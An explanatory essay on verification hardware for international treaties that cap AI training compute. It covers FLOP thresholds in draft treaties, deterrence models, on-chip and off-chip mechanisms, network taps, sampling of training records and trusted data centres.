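# Verification hardware in treaties on AI development: the case for including it and for developing it jointly

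## What an AI development treaty would limit, and what hardware could check

An AI development treaty is a binding agreement between states that limits or sets conditions on the training or use of advanced AI systems. No treaty yet caps how much computation a country may use to train AI. Researchers have drafted several, and all of them face the same practical problem, which is that rival states would have to check what each other's computer chips are doing. Verification hardware means physical devices and chip features that could do this checking or limit the chips directly. Many researchers conclude that a treaty would include agreements on such hardware and a commitment to develop the missing parts together. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to working and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the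 least mature.

### What a treaty might restrict

One of the fullest drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects AI far smarter than humans to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop work towards such systems. Its central rule concerns training, in which a developer repeatedly runs data through a model to set its internal parameters. Training takes a huge amount of arithmetic, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation on numbers with a fractional part.

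The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs the coalition's approval and has to accept monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would cover runs of a size that companies have already completed.

In its simplest form, a rule of this kind reads: no training run above a set number of FLOP without permission. The number is a product of things that an outsider could in principle count:

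total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of use

Researchers compare other data-centre chips with Nvidia's H100 and give a cluster's size in "H100-equivalents". An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, though developers rarely get near that maximum. Assuming they reach 40 per cent of it, 1,000 H100s would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, 10,000 would take about three days, and 16 would take roughly five years. Anyone who knows how many chips a country has, and how hard and how long they ran, can calculate an upper limit on the size of any training run there.

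Where to set the threshold is an open question. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals, four of which give a figure: the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The highest threshold for a ban among these four is a thousand times the lowest.

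| Proposal | Permission or monitoring from | Ban on training above | Ban on computing speed above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | no figure |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | no figure | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

Domestic law already uses compute thresholds. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023 imposed reporting duties above its own threshold, but another order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari points out that both relied on figures from the developers, with no independent technical check.

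MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research describes training compute as a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that a cap on FLOP would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained under it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the level at which their draft requires any approval. They would therefore also restrict research on AI algorithms, relying on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work because devices on chips cannot detect new ideas.

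The MIRI draft also requires any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) to be in a monitored facility. By the arithmetic above, a cluster at that limit would need five years for a banned run, but only about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold for needing permission. The limit therefore makes the ban much harder to evade than the permission requirement.

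Other rules would apply to models after training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers may deploy a powerful model widely only after testing how much it would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. To check compliance, the other side has to know that the deployed model is the one that was tested. Hardware could help establish which model, data and code a set of chips ran.

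A treaty might also restrict AI research done by AI systems. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, amodo wants governments to be able to pace this research. A cap on training is poorly suited to limiting it, because it consists largely of running finished models. Scher and colleagues accept that once AI can automate much of AI development, a treaty would have to control inference (running models) as well as training.

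### Verification and enforcement

Verification means checking that a party keeps to an agreement, usually by detecting violations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher, 2024) defines verification tools in much the same way. Verification need not be perfect. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) uses a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defence: a party should detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the violator the benefit. Under this standard, missing a run slightly over the FLOP limit is tolerable, since the violator gains little from it. But detection has to be fast, because a cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run between two weekly inspections.

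Finke describes two ways the literature envisions enforcing a treaty after a violation. In one, the violation leads to sanctions or a referral to the UN Security Council, as under other treaties. In the other, the signatories jointly hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt AI development by withholding its key. Finke hopes for the keys but assumes the more pessimistic case, in which no signatory can halt another's AI development. Material penalties would then have little effect on great powers, which would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

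With the keys, one device can serve both functions. A chip that reports its work to a foreign inspector helps verify compliance, and one that stops when the inspector withholds a licence also enforces the rule. Baker and colleagues urge caution about hardware that does both, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A state might well accept a chip that only reports its work but refuse one that an inspector can stop.

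Verifying the FLOP rule also involves two tasks, and Baker and colleagues build their framework around them. A verifier has to establish that declared chips, meaning those a party has reported to the treaty body, did only what the party says they did. The verifier also has to establish that no large stock of undeclared chips is in use elsewhere. Verification hardware helps mostly with declared chips. Scher and colleagues argue that if inspectors did not know where the chips were, owners could probably evade even remote reporting, for instance by never installing the required firmware.

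### Why proposals centre on chips

AI development requires data, algorithms and chips. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy and send without leaving anything to count. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues for hardware because chips are physical objects, so states can place verifiable controls on them more easily than on data or algorithms. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, written by independent scientists, makes a similar case. The most capable models need enormous computing resources, an amount that has doubled about every six months for a decade, and these resources sit in large clusters that outsiders can detect and measure.

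Few firms can make the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in July 2026, Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the advanced packaging that frontier AI chips need. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a treaty body could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. They considered only technical feasibility, and they warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles may block this before technical limits do. The concentration may also not last, and Ansari thinks the period in which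 a treaty could use it is already narrowing.

Controlling the factories would not affect chips that have already left them. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million more are in China, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unidentified owners. The count excludes gaming processors. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful of those are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so a treaty might have to cover them or require their makers to limit what they can do.

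Counting chips also does not reveal what they compute. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes a permitted computation from a prohibited one. The proposed hardware is meant to create such a trace.

### On-chip mechanisms, off-chip devices and an ambiguous name

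An on-chip mechanism is a feature of an AI chip, or of its firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip), that reports or limits the chip's use. One example already on sale is confidential computing, which lets two parties run agreed code on private data and learn only the result. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers it good enough to start with for commercial models, but would not rely on it against a determined attack by the United States or China.

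An off-chip device is separate equipment attached to chips, cables or racks. For instance, a network tap copies the data that passes between chips so that analysts can compare it with the work the owner declared.

The usual term, hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM), has no single definition in the literature. Harack and colleagues apply it to both on-chip and off-chip hardware. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* uses it narrowly, for controls embedded "directly onto AI chips", and Koopmanschap and Barten likewise distinguish on-chip HEMs from outside measurements of power and network traffic. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe HEMs by their functions, which are reporting the amount of compute used, the layout of a cluster or its location, and they add that HEMs can enforce policy. Classifications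 also differ for one well-known design, the "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or FlexHEG, in which a second processor in a sealed enclosure monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. Ansari lists it under on-chip metering, while Baker and colleagues list it with off-chip network taps.

The prediction that a treaty would include HEMs is much easier to defend in the broad sense than in the narrow one. In the narrow sense, it means that rivals will agree on the internal design of chips, which are among the most complex objects anyone makes. Harack and colleagues expect new on-chip features to need the cooperation of firms such as Nvidia and Huawei and to take several years to spread, and they know of no way to check the full structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. In the broad sense, a treaty would qualify if it put tamper-evident power meters on server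 racks, so that any interference left traces an inspector could find. Factories with older technology could make many such devices, and owners could fit some of them to chips they already have. Someone can accept the broad prediction and still think that no government will ever let a rival shape the design of its chips.

### The claim and its rivals

The claim, which uses the broad sense, is that a treaty limiting AI development would probably include agreements on verification hardware, and that it would commit its parties to jointly develop any such hardware that does not yet exist.

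States could include verification hardware in a treaty without developing it jointly, by agreeing on equipment that is already for sale and leaving the research to companies or national laboratories. They could also fund joint research for years without agreeing to install anything. The MIRI draft has elements of both inclusion and joint development. Inspectors have continuous physical access to the chips from the beginning, while the coalition works on tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms that would later permit more uses of AI with fewer inspections.

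Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight existing proposals. Seven call for on-site inspectors, and four call for both on-chip and off-chip verification. Aaron Scher is an author of three of those four, so they are not fully independent of one another.

Researchers who favour including verification hardware argue that rivals need it to check each other's computations closely enough without exposing their secrets. A second group would start with inspectors and existing equipment, and add new hardware later if it is shown to work. Sceptics expect AI agreements to do without hardware verification and to rely instead on intelligence services, reputation, or promises modest enough to need little checking.

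## The argument that a treaty would need verification hardware

The argument for putting verification hardware in a treaty is that rival states would not trust each other to keep limits on AI development without it. A state that secretly broke a limit could gain a large lead over one that kept to it, and neither side can tell from outside what the other's data centres are computing. Letting inspectors examine everything inside would expose each state's models, its companies' trade secrets and its military work. The parties would therefore want a way to check something narrow, such as whether any training run went over the limit, while revealing little else. Engineers can in principle build a device that outputs only the result of that check, whereas an inspector walking through a data centre would learn more.

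### The assurance problem

Two adversaries may both prefer an agreement to a race and still fail to sign one, because neither knows whether the other will comply. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, call this the assurance dilemma. They cite an interview in which the US vice-president, JD Vance, was asked whether the United States would pause frontier AI development if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

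How tempting it is to cheat depends on what a head start is worth. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, the last of three reports on the FlexHEG design, model AI development as a race between two blocs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that harms both sides. Let U be the value of winning, D the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that the first side to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. Neither side gains by defecting as long as

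U × (1 − D) × w < 1

In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, so the agreement holds as long as the defector's chance of winning is below 0.74. If winning is worth 2, that limit falls to about 0.56. Quick detection helps because it shortens the defector's head start. If the other side found out at once, the defector's chance of winning would be near 0.5, and the agreement would hold unless winning were worth more than about 2.2.

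Aarne and Petrie add that above a certain risk of catastrophe, cooperation is stable however large the head start. They give this threshold as 1/U, but their own inequality implies 1 − 1/U. For U = 1.5, the correct threshold is about 33 per cent rather than 67, which helps their case, but for any U above 2 the correction raises the threshold and weakens their case. The model also treats domination by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that most states would rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI, and that allowing for this would make racing more attractive.

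Two recent papers on competition between firms also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show that firms find it harder to sustain a slower pace when they can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms that raise the risk of a shared disaster as they advance. If monitoring is very noisy, both may race forever, because if one stopped, the other would learn of it too late to reciprocate.

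Better monitoring does not always help in the second model. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection gives each firm a reason to wait for proof that its rival has stopped, and this can eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early. Stopping becomes self-enforcing only when detection is fast enough. In issue 468 of his AI newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark concludes from the paper that any slowdown would need tools for verifying what companies report. If the result about monitoring also applies to states, which neither paper attempts to show, a slow or patchy verification system could sometimes do more harm than none.

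### How likely detection has to be

A simpler calculation gives the reliability that a treaty needs. Set the payoff from complying at zero. Let G be the gain from cheating without being caught, L the loss if caught, and p the probability of detection. The expected payoff from cheating is then

(1 − p)G − pL

A party complies when this is zero or less, which means when

p ≥ G / (G + L)

For G = 3 and L = 1, the other side has to detect cheating at least 75 per cent of the time. If G rises to 9, the figure is 90 per cent. If G stays at 3 and the parties can raise L to 3, it drops to 50 per cent. Finke, however, doubts that material penalties would have much effect on great powers. If that is right, L stays small and deterrence depends mostly on reliable detection.

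By Nitze's standard, only timely detection counts towards p. A violator will also pick the route that the other side is least likely to notice, so p has to be the probability of detecting the best-hidden violation, including one that uses undeclared chips.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, derive a fuller version for a state that could secretly arm in any of many successive periods. The state keeps a deal if

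δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret arms effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the extra value the deal creates compared with its collapse. W is what the state could expect from a conflict once armed, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, k is the cost of arming, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the most the state could lose by cheating, weighted by the chance that the cheating is discovered. The right side is the expected benefit of arming minus its cost.

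The faster a secret effort can succeed, and the more it would shift the balance of power, the better the monitoring has to be. Coe and Vaynman also expect limits on warships to be easier to monitor than limits on cyber weapons, because warships are large and look nothing like civilian goods. If the treaty's supporters are right about how quickly AI training could change the balance of power, limits on it would need good monitoring and would also be hard to monitor.

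### What outsiders can see

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect violations. Five need no permission from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. These work best for finding large facilities and unusual purchases. Measuring a site's electricity use can also give a rough estimate of the total FLOP it has performed.

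That total does not show how the owner used it. Running 10,000 H100s for a month at 40 per cent of their maximum speed performs about 10²⁵ FLOP. This could be one training run at ten times the limit in the MIRI draft, a thousand runs of about 10²² FLOP (the level at which the draft starts to require approval), or a month of answering customers' questions. The electricity bill could be much the same in each case. Wasil and colleagues accept that a state relying only on its own intelligence gathering has limited ability to identify software-level violations.

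Inspections of AI development are also harder to schedule than inspections of nuclear plants. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse explain that nuclear inspectors can base the frequency of their visits on a state's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Nobody can yet predict AI progress well enough to calculate an equivalent. They see this as a reason to monitor continuously, on the chips themselves.

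Inspectors have one reliable option, which is to confirm that the chips are off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort that works even when all monitoring leaves doubt, since an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. But a shutdown also ends permitted work. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe this in *Dual Use Deception* as a general dilemma for arms control, in which states want to curb military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tools that let permitted work continue would make governments more willing to join. The need for verification hardware therefore depends partly on how much AI computing the parties want to keep.

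### The cost of being watched

A state could in principle prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect anything at any time. Coe and Vaynman argue that states seldom do this, because monitoring reveals more than compliance. Any deal needs monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating but doesn't reveal so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

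Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They attribute this to a fear that the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the outside world, which in their view contributed to the 2003 war. They find the same problem between the world wars, when Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, and throughout the Cold War. The arms races in the settings they study account for almost 40 per cent of all arming worldwide in the past two centuries. This suggests that the problem is common, though it does not prove that the trade-off caused all of that arming.

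The severity of the trade-off depends on how intrusive the checks have to be and which other secrets are "colocated" with the thing being checked. In Coe and Vaynman's example, inspectors can check a ban on producing fissile material by visiting a few large plants. To check a ban on turning that material into weapons, they might have to search many military bases for a small activity that resembles conventional explosives testing.

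A limit on AI training shares features with both. Large training runs happen in a few big facilities, but they look like permitted computing and take place beside valuable secrets. A data centre may hold a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Other customers, including a defence ministry, may be using the same building. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky for a state with a free press and civilian-owned sites than for a secretive one, so identical inspections could be much riskier for one party than for the other.

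The simple compliance condition can also include the harm to a party from being monitored. Suppose the treaty is worth 2 to a party before that harm, on the same scale as G and L. The party then stays in only if it expects the harm from what the other side learns to be less than 2. With G = 3 and L = 1 as before, three ways of monitoring might compare as follows. The figures are illustrative, not measured.

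| Method (illustrative figures) | Probability of detection | Cost of being watched | Deters cheating (at least 0.75)? | Worth joining (cost below 2)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellites and other outside intelligence | 0.40 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Open inspection | 0.95 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Narrow-answer hardware | 0.80 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |

Only the hardware passes both tests, but that depends on the assumptions in its row. If a party thought there was a one-in-three chance that its rival could secretly defeat the device, the effective probability of detection would fall to about 0.53 and the treaty would no longer deter cheating. The inspection row assumes that inspectors see everything. Restricting what they see would lower both its detection probability and its cost. A scheme with a detection probability of 0.8 and a cost of 1.5 would also pass, and proposals built around inspectors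 are meant to achieve this.

Coe and Vaynman's model also supports limiting what monitoring reveals. In the model, two states would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat and even with imperfect monitoring, if the monitoring had no effect on how either side would fare in a conflict. A device that proved compliance and revealed nothing else would come close to meeting that condition.

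Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse suggest two ways to limit what verification reveals. A FlexHEG could check compliance where the work is done, so that no details of the work leave the site. A party could also use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They acknowledge that in 2025 such proofs required too much computation for all but narrow uses in AI. Ammann also helped write the FlexHEG reports, so she is partly arguing for her own design.

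Even an ideal device would remove only one obstacle to a treaty. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides have to be open in principle to a deal before it is useful to discuss enforcement. Governments have also signed agreements with very little verification. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, uncertainty after a change of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible.

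A device could correctly show that nobody exceeded a FLOP limit and still miss dangers that come from elsewhere. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, expects hardware controls to be insufficient for preventing misuse, partly because people can adapt models that are already widely available.

### Two kinds of agreement that hardware could permit

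Aarne and Petrie describe two main kinds of agreement that devices like FlexHEGs would make possible. In a verification-based agreement, a group of states, ideally including every state that can make AI chips, would fit the devices to a significant share of their data-centre chips and use them to prove that they were following agreed norms. The devices would not prevent violations, but a state that broke the norms or refused to provide proof would face retaliation through other channels, and the other states would probably stop complying too. Chip owners would always know what they were being asked to prove, and could refuse.

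In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips would enforce the rules automatically. For example, they could block the training of a model above a compute threshold unless it had passed certain safety checks. Changing the rules would take cryptographic signatures from all or a large fraction of the parties. In the basic version that Aarne and Petrie propose, each update would expire after a period such as three months, so that nobody could keep running an old version. If the parties could not agree on a new update, a majority could extend the current one. A state that wanted to leave the agreement would first have to make a stock of unrestricted chips, which would give the others time to react.

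Rulesets are much harder to build. A chip would need a program that could decide from technical information alone whether a computation was dangerous, although the danger often depends on what people later do with the result. Aarne and Petrie suggest a compromise in which the chips block a few especially dangerous kinds of training, and developers share verifiable safety tests for other powerful models.

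A broken ruleset could also be worse than none. If one state secretly found a way around the restrictions, it could pull ahead in AI development while its rivals' chips remained restricted. It might then be able to refuse to sign any update that would lift the restrictions on the others. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make rulesets unacceptable to important states.

Aarne and Petrie therefore expect verification-based agreements to be more stable in most cases. Once a side detects a violation, it can abandon the limits immediately, which keeps the first defector's advantage small. But both sides would still have many unrestricted chips, so a collapse could set off a very fast race. A ruleset would be safer if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of defecting, but in April 2025 they did not find such a rapid advantage particularly plausible. The argument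 for including hardware in a treaty therefore does not depend on governments accepting chips that can block their own use.

Either kind of agreement could also include operating licences for individual chips. Suppose a government reports some of its chips lost, and its rival suspects they are in a secret data centre. If the missing chips could not run without a new licence, and the rival could verify that nobody had issued one, the loss would be less alarming.

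### What eight proposals include

Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals gives some idea of how widely researchers have adopted hardware verification. Their table marks a proposal under a type of measure if the proposal includes at least one policy of that type. At least two of the original papers propose more hardware than the table shows.

Wasil and colleagues include chip-based reporting, in which a chip's firmware or nearby networking equipment automatically signals forbidden use, but the table leaves their entry for on-chip verification blank. It also leaves that entry blank for Al Ramiah and colleagues, who describe both FlexHEGs and tamper-proof limits on a chip's FLOP, with digital "receipts" that auditors could check. Correcting these two entries changes the totals:

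| Type of hardware | Proposals marked in the comparison | After the two corrections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On-chip verification mechanisms | 4 | 6 |
| Off-chip verification devices | 4 | 4 or 5 |
| Hardware limits on what chips can do | 6 | 6 |
| At least one of the above | 7 | 8 |

The off-chip total is uncertain because Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest fitting existing chips with secure modules that track their use, and it is debatable whether these modules count as off-chip.

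All eight proposals therefore include some form of verification hardware in the broad sense, but the way Koopmanschap and Barten chose the proposals made this result likely. They considered agreements that rely on controlling hardware, and excluded proposals that discuss only institutions or introduce a single policy. People who thought an AI treaty could work with only intelligence and reputation would have had little reason to write a proposal that met these criteria.

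A proposal can also have a mark in the table even if its authors don't consider the hardware essential. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one of the eight sources lists up to a hundred policies. Wasil and colleagues call hardware-dependent methods a promising but long-term goal, and Al Ramiah and colleagues say that FlexHEGs still need significant research. The eight also have links besides Scher's authorship of three proposals. Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from work at MIRI, and Koopmanschap co-wrote both their proposal and the comparison.

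More importantly, researchers who chose computing power as their subject wrote these proposals, and they were not negotiating for a government. None of them had to persuade a defence ministry to accept a foreign-approved device in its data centres. The count shows that people who design compute treaties usually include hardware, but it is weak evidence of what governments would sign. Coe and Vaynman's cases are better evidence, since they involve states that turned down intrusive monitoring even though refusing did them great harm. But those states were mostly refusing inspectors, and a government that refuses a rival's inspectors might refuse its devices too.

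## How verification hardware would check a limit on AI training

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could complete about ten runs of that size in a month. Its operator might say that the chips spent the month on smaller training runs and on answering customers' questions. An inspector, working for the other side or for a treaty body, would have to check this without seeing the models, the data or the code.

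Harack and colleagues describe a scheme for checking such a limit. The operator's data centre produces a record of its work that nobody can alter later, and a separate data centre, trusted by both sides, checks it. Nobody has built the whole scheme, although many of its parts resemble equipment already in use.

### Declaring the work

The scheme depends on knowing what equipment is in the building. Inspectors compare the machines and cabling with the design and confirm that no unmonitored connection leads outside. They return when the operator replaces or rearranges hardware, and at random times. Between visits, cameras and acoustic sensors can detect someone opening a rack, but not what the chips are computing.

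For each training run, the operator prepares a training plan containing the training data, the algorithm, the settings and the model's starting weights. Anyone who had the plan could reproduce the model almost exactly. During the run, the operator also records a transcript, which includes copies of the weights saved at intervals. The operator keeps both the plan and the transcript and gives the inspector only a short claim, for example that one run used 2,000 chips for 12 days and took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP.

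The starting weights matter because an operator could split a banned run into several smaller ones, each continuing from the previous one's weights. Harack and colleagues mention a possible rule against this, under which a developer who declares a new model would have to name a verifiable source of random numbers for its starting weights. If the first saved weights do not match those numbers, the run is probably continuing an earlier one, and the inspector should add the FLOP of the two runs together.

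### Recording the traffic

Next, the inspector needs a record that the operator cannot rewrite. Network taps can create one using hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. In practice, nobody can reconstruct a large, unpredictable file from its hash or find a different file with the same hash. An operator who hands over a hash therefore keeps the file private but cannot later substitute another.

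Harack and colleagues propose network equipment that saves a full copy of each message for the operator and sends only a hash to the inspector. Recording every link between chips would produce an impractical amount of data, so they would record only what enters and leaves each pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of closely connected chips, and the whole building. Someone trying to smuggle data out would then have to defeat at least two separate devices. It is still an open question how large a pod can be before too much happens unseen inside it.

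*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives a detailed design for the tap at the edge of the building, which each side could use without trusting the other's processors. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without any electronics, gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the inspector, so the operator can recompute each hash and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The device also overwrites parts of each message's header that could carry hidden information, using random numbers to which both sides contribute. It releases messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing reveals as little as possible.

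Cankaya and colleagues had not demonstrated the device in hardware when they published the design in June 2026. They expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months. The design is mainly for traffic between customers and finished models. It makes undeclared results hard to take out of the building but does not prevent undeclared work inside. Checking a limit on training would also require the taps between pods, because the pods exchange data throughout a large run.

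### Picking segments at random

Rerunning a month of work would take another month on an equally large cluster, so the inspector checks a sample. Suppose each segment of the record covers one hour of work by a pod of 72 chips. A data centre with 10,000 H100s would have about 139 pods and would produce about 100,000 segments a month. Once the operator has committed to all of them and can no longer change the record, the inspector picks some at random, so the operator cannot predict which ones will be checked.

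If a fraction q of the segments is false and the inspector checks k of them, the probability of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 5 per cent and k = 60, the chance of detection is about 95 per cent. In a stricter example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks detect false reports in 0.1 per cent of the records with 96 per cent confidence. The formula does not include the total number of segments, so a larger data centre needs more checks only if the violation makes up a smaller share of its work.

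For the example rule, q is roughly the hidden run's share of the month's computing:

| Size of hidden run | Size of data centre | Share of the month's work | Checks needed for 95 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 10 per cent | 29 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 100,000 H100s | 1 per cent | 299 |
| 10²² FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |

One pod of the same type could rerun 29 segments in just over a day. Finding a run at the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP would occupy about four pods for a month. Checking the ban by sampling would therefore take little compute, and checking the permission requirement would take more but still be practical.

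The formula covers only work the operator has declared. If the operator trains a banned model on chips it reports as idle, every declared segment may be true and sampling will find nothing. The inspector therefore also has to add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done, which Scher calls compute accounting. If the total leaves too little unexplained capacity for a banned run, the operator has shown that no such run took place there.

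The sum is hard to get right because, as Scher points out, chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. A run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP might therefore have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵, and the gap of 5 × 10²⁴ is five times the limit in the MIRI draft. Rerunning the operator's code should show how much of the gap comes from this repetition. Power meters provide a separate estimate of the total, but Baker and colleagues list predicting the speed and power use of a given workload on a given cluster as an open problem. They also want tests for code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

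### Rerunning the work in a trusted data centre

The operator encrypts the chosen segments and sends them to the data centre that both sides trust. Computers there recompute the hashes and compare them with those the inspector already holds. If the hashes differ, the operator has sent something other than the original data. If they match, the computers load the weights from the start of the segment, feed in the recorded inputs, run the declared code and compare the results with the recorded ones. They can also count the operations and check the total against the operator's claim. Only the result, "matches" or "does not match", leaves the building, and the facility then deletes the data.

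Harack and colleagues would put the facility under the control of a third country or an international institution, preferably in a state not closely aligned with either side. Both sides would inspect and monitor it, and nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Each might reserve the right to wipe or destroy everything in it that can store data, in case someone tried to seize the building. The parties could also build several facilities in different countries, so that no single host could extract concessions by threatening a shutdown.

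Both sides would review the checking software before it ran. The inspector might still want to keep some tests secret, since an operator who knew them could prepare a model to pass. If the automatic checks gave an unclear answer, a human assessor could examine the data inside the building and send out only a pass or fail result. The assessor would remember what they saw, so Harack and colleagues suggest restrictions such as barring assessors from working for governments or leading AI firms for some years.

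The trusted data centre is probably the least certain part of the scheme. Harack and colleagues say that securing one raises problems with no publicly known robust solutions, and they call its feasibility a major crux for AI verification. It helps that a facility used only for checking could be small, since it would need only a few pods for each large data centre it served, and that it could operate without an internet connection.

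Checking after the fact also leaves a delay. The 10,000 H100s could finish a banned run in about three days, possibly before the inspector had picked any segments to check. Harack and colleagues describe a way to stop the operator from using the resulting model before the checks are done. Hardware would encrypt the model with two keys, one from each side, as it left the training cluster, and the inspector would release its key only after the checks. Another option is to lock the training chips until the trusted data centre has approved the training plan. Either method would let the inspector delay the operator's work.

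### Why honest work may not match exactly

Two chips can run the same program on the same data and get slightly different answers because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, the sum rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but they add up huge numbers of products in parallel, and the order of the additions depends on the chip model, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once.

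These differences can change what a model writes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran one input 1,000 times through the same model and software. The model always picked the word fragment it scored highest, with no randomness intended, but the runs still produced 80 different outputs. An inspector who demanded an exact match would accuse many honest operators.

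Karvonen and colleagues developed a test that allows for rounding. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the operator and the inspector start from the same random seed, they add the same random numbers, so only small numerical differences can lead them to pick different tokens. More than 98 per cent of tokens then match.

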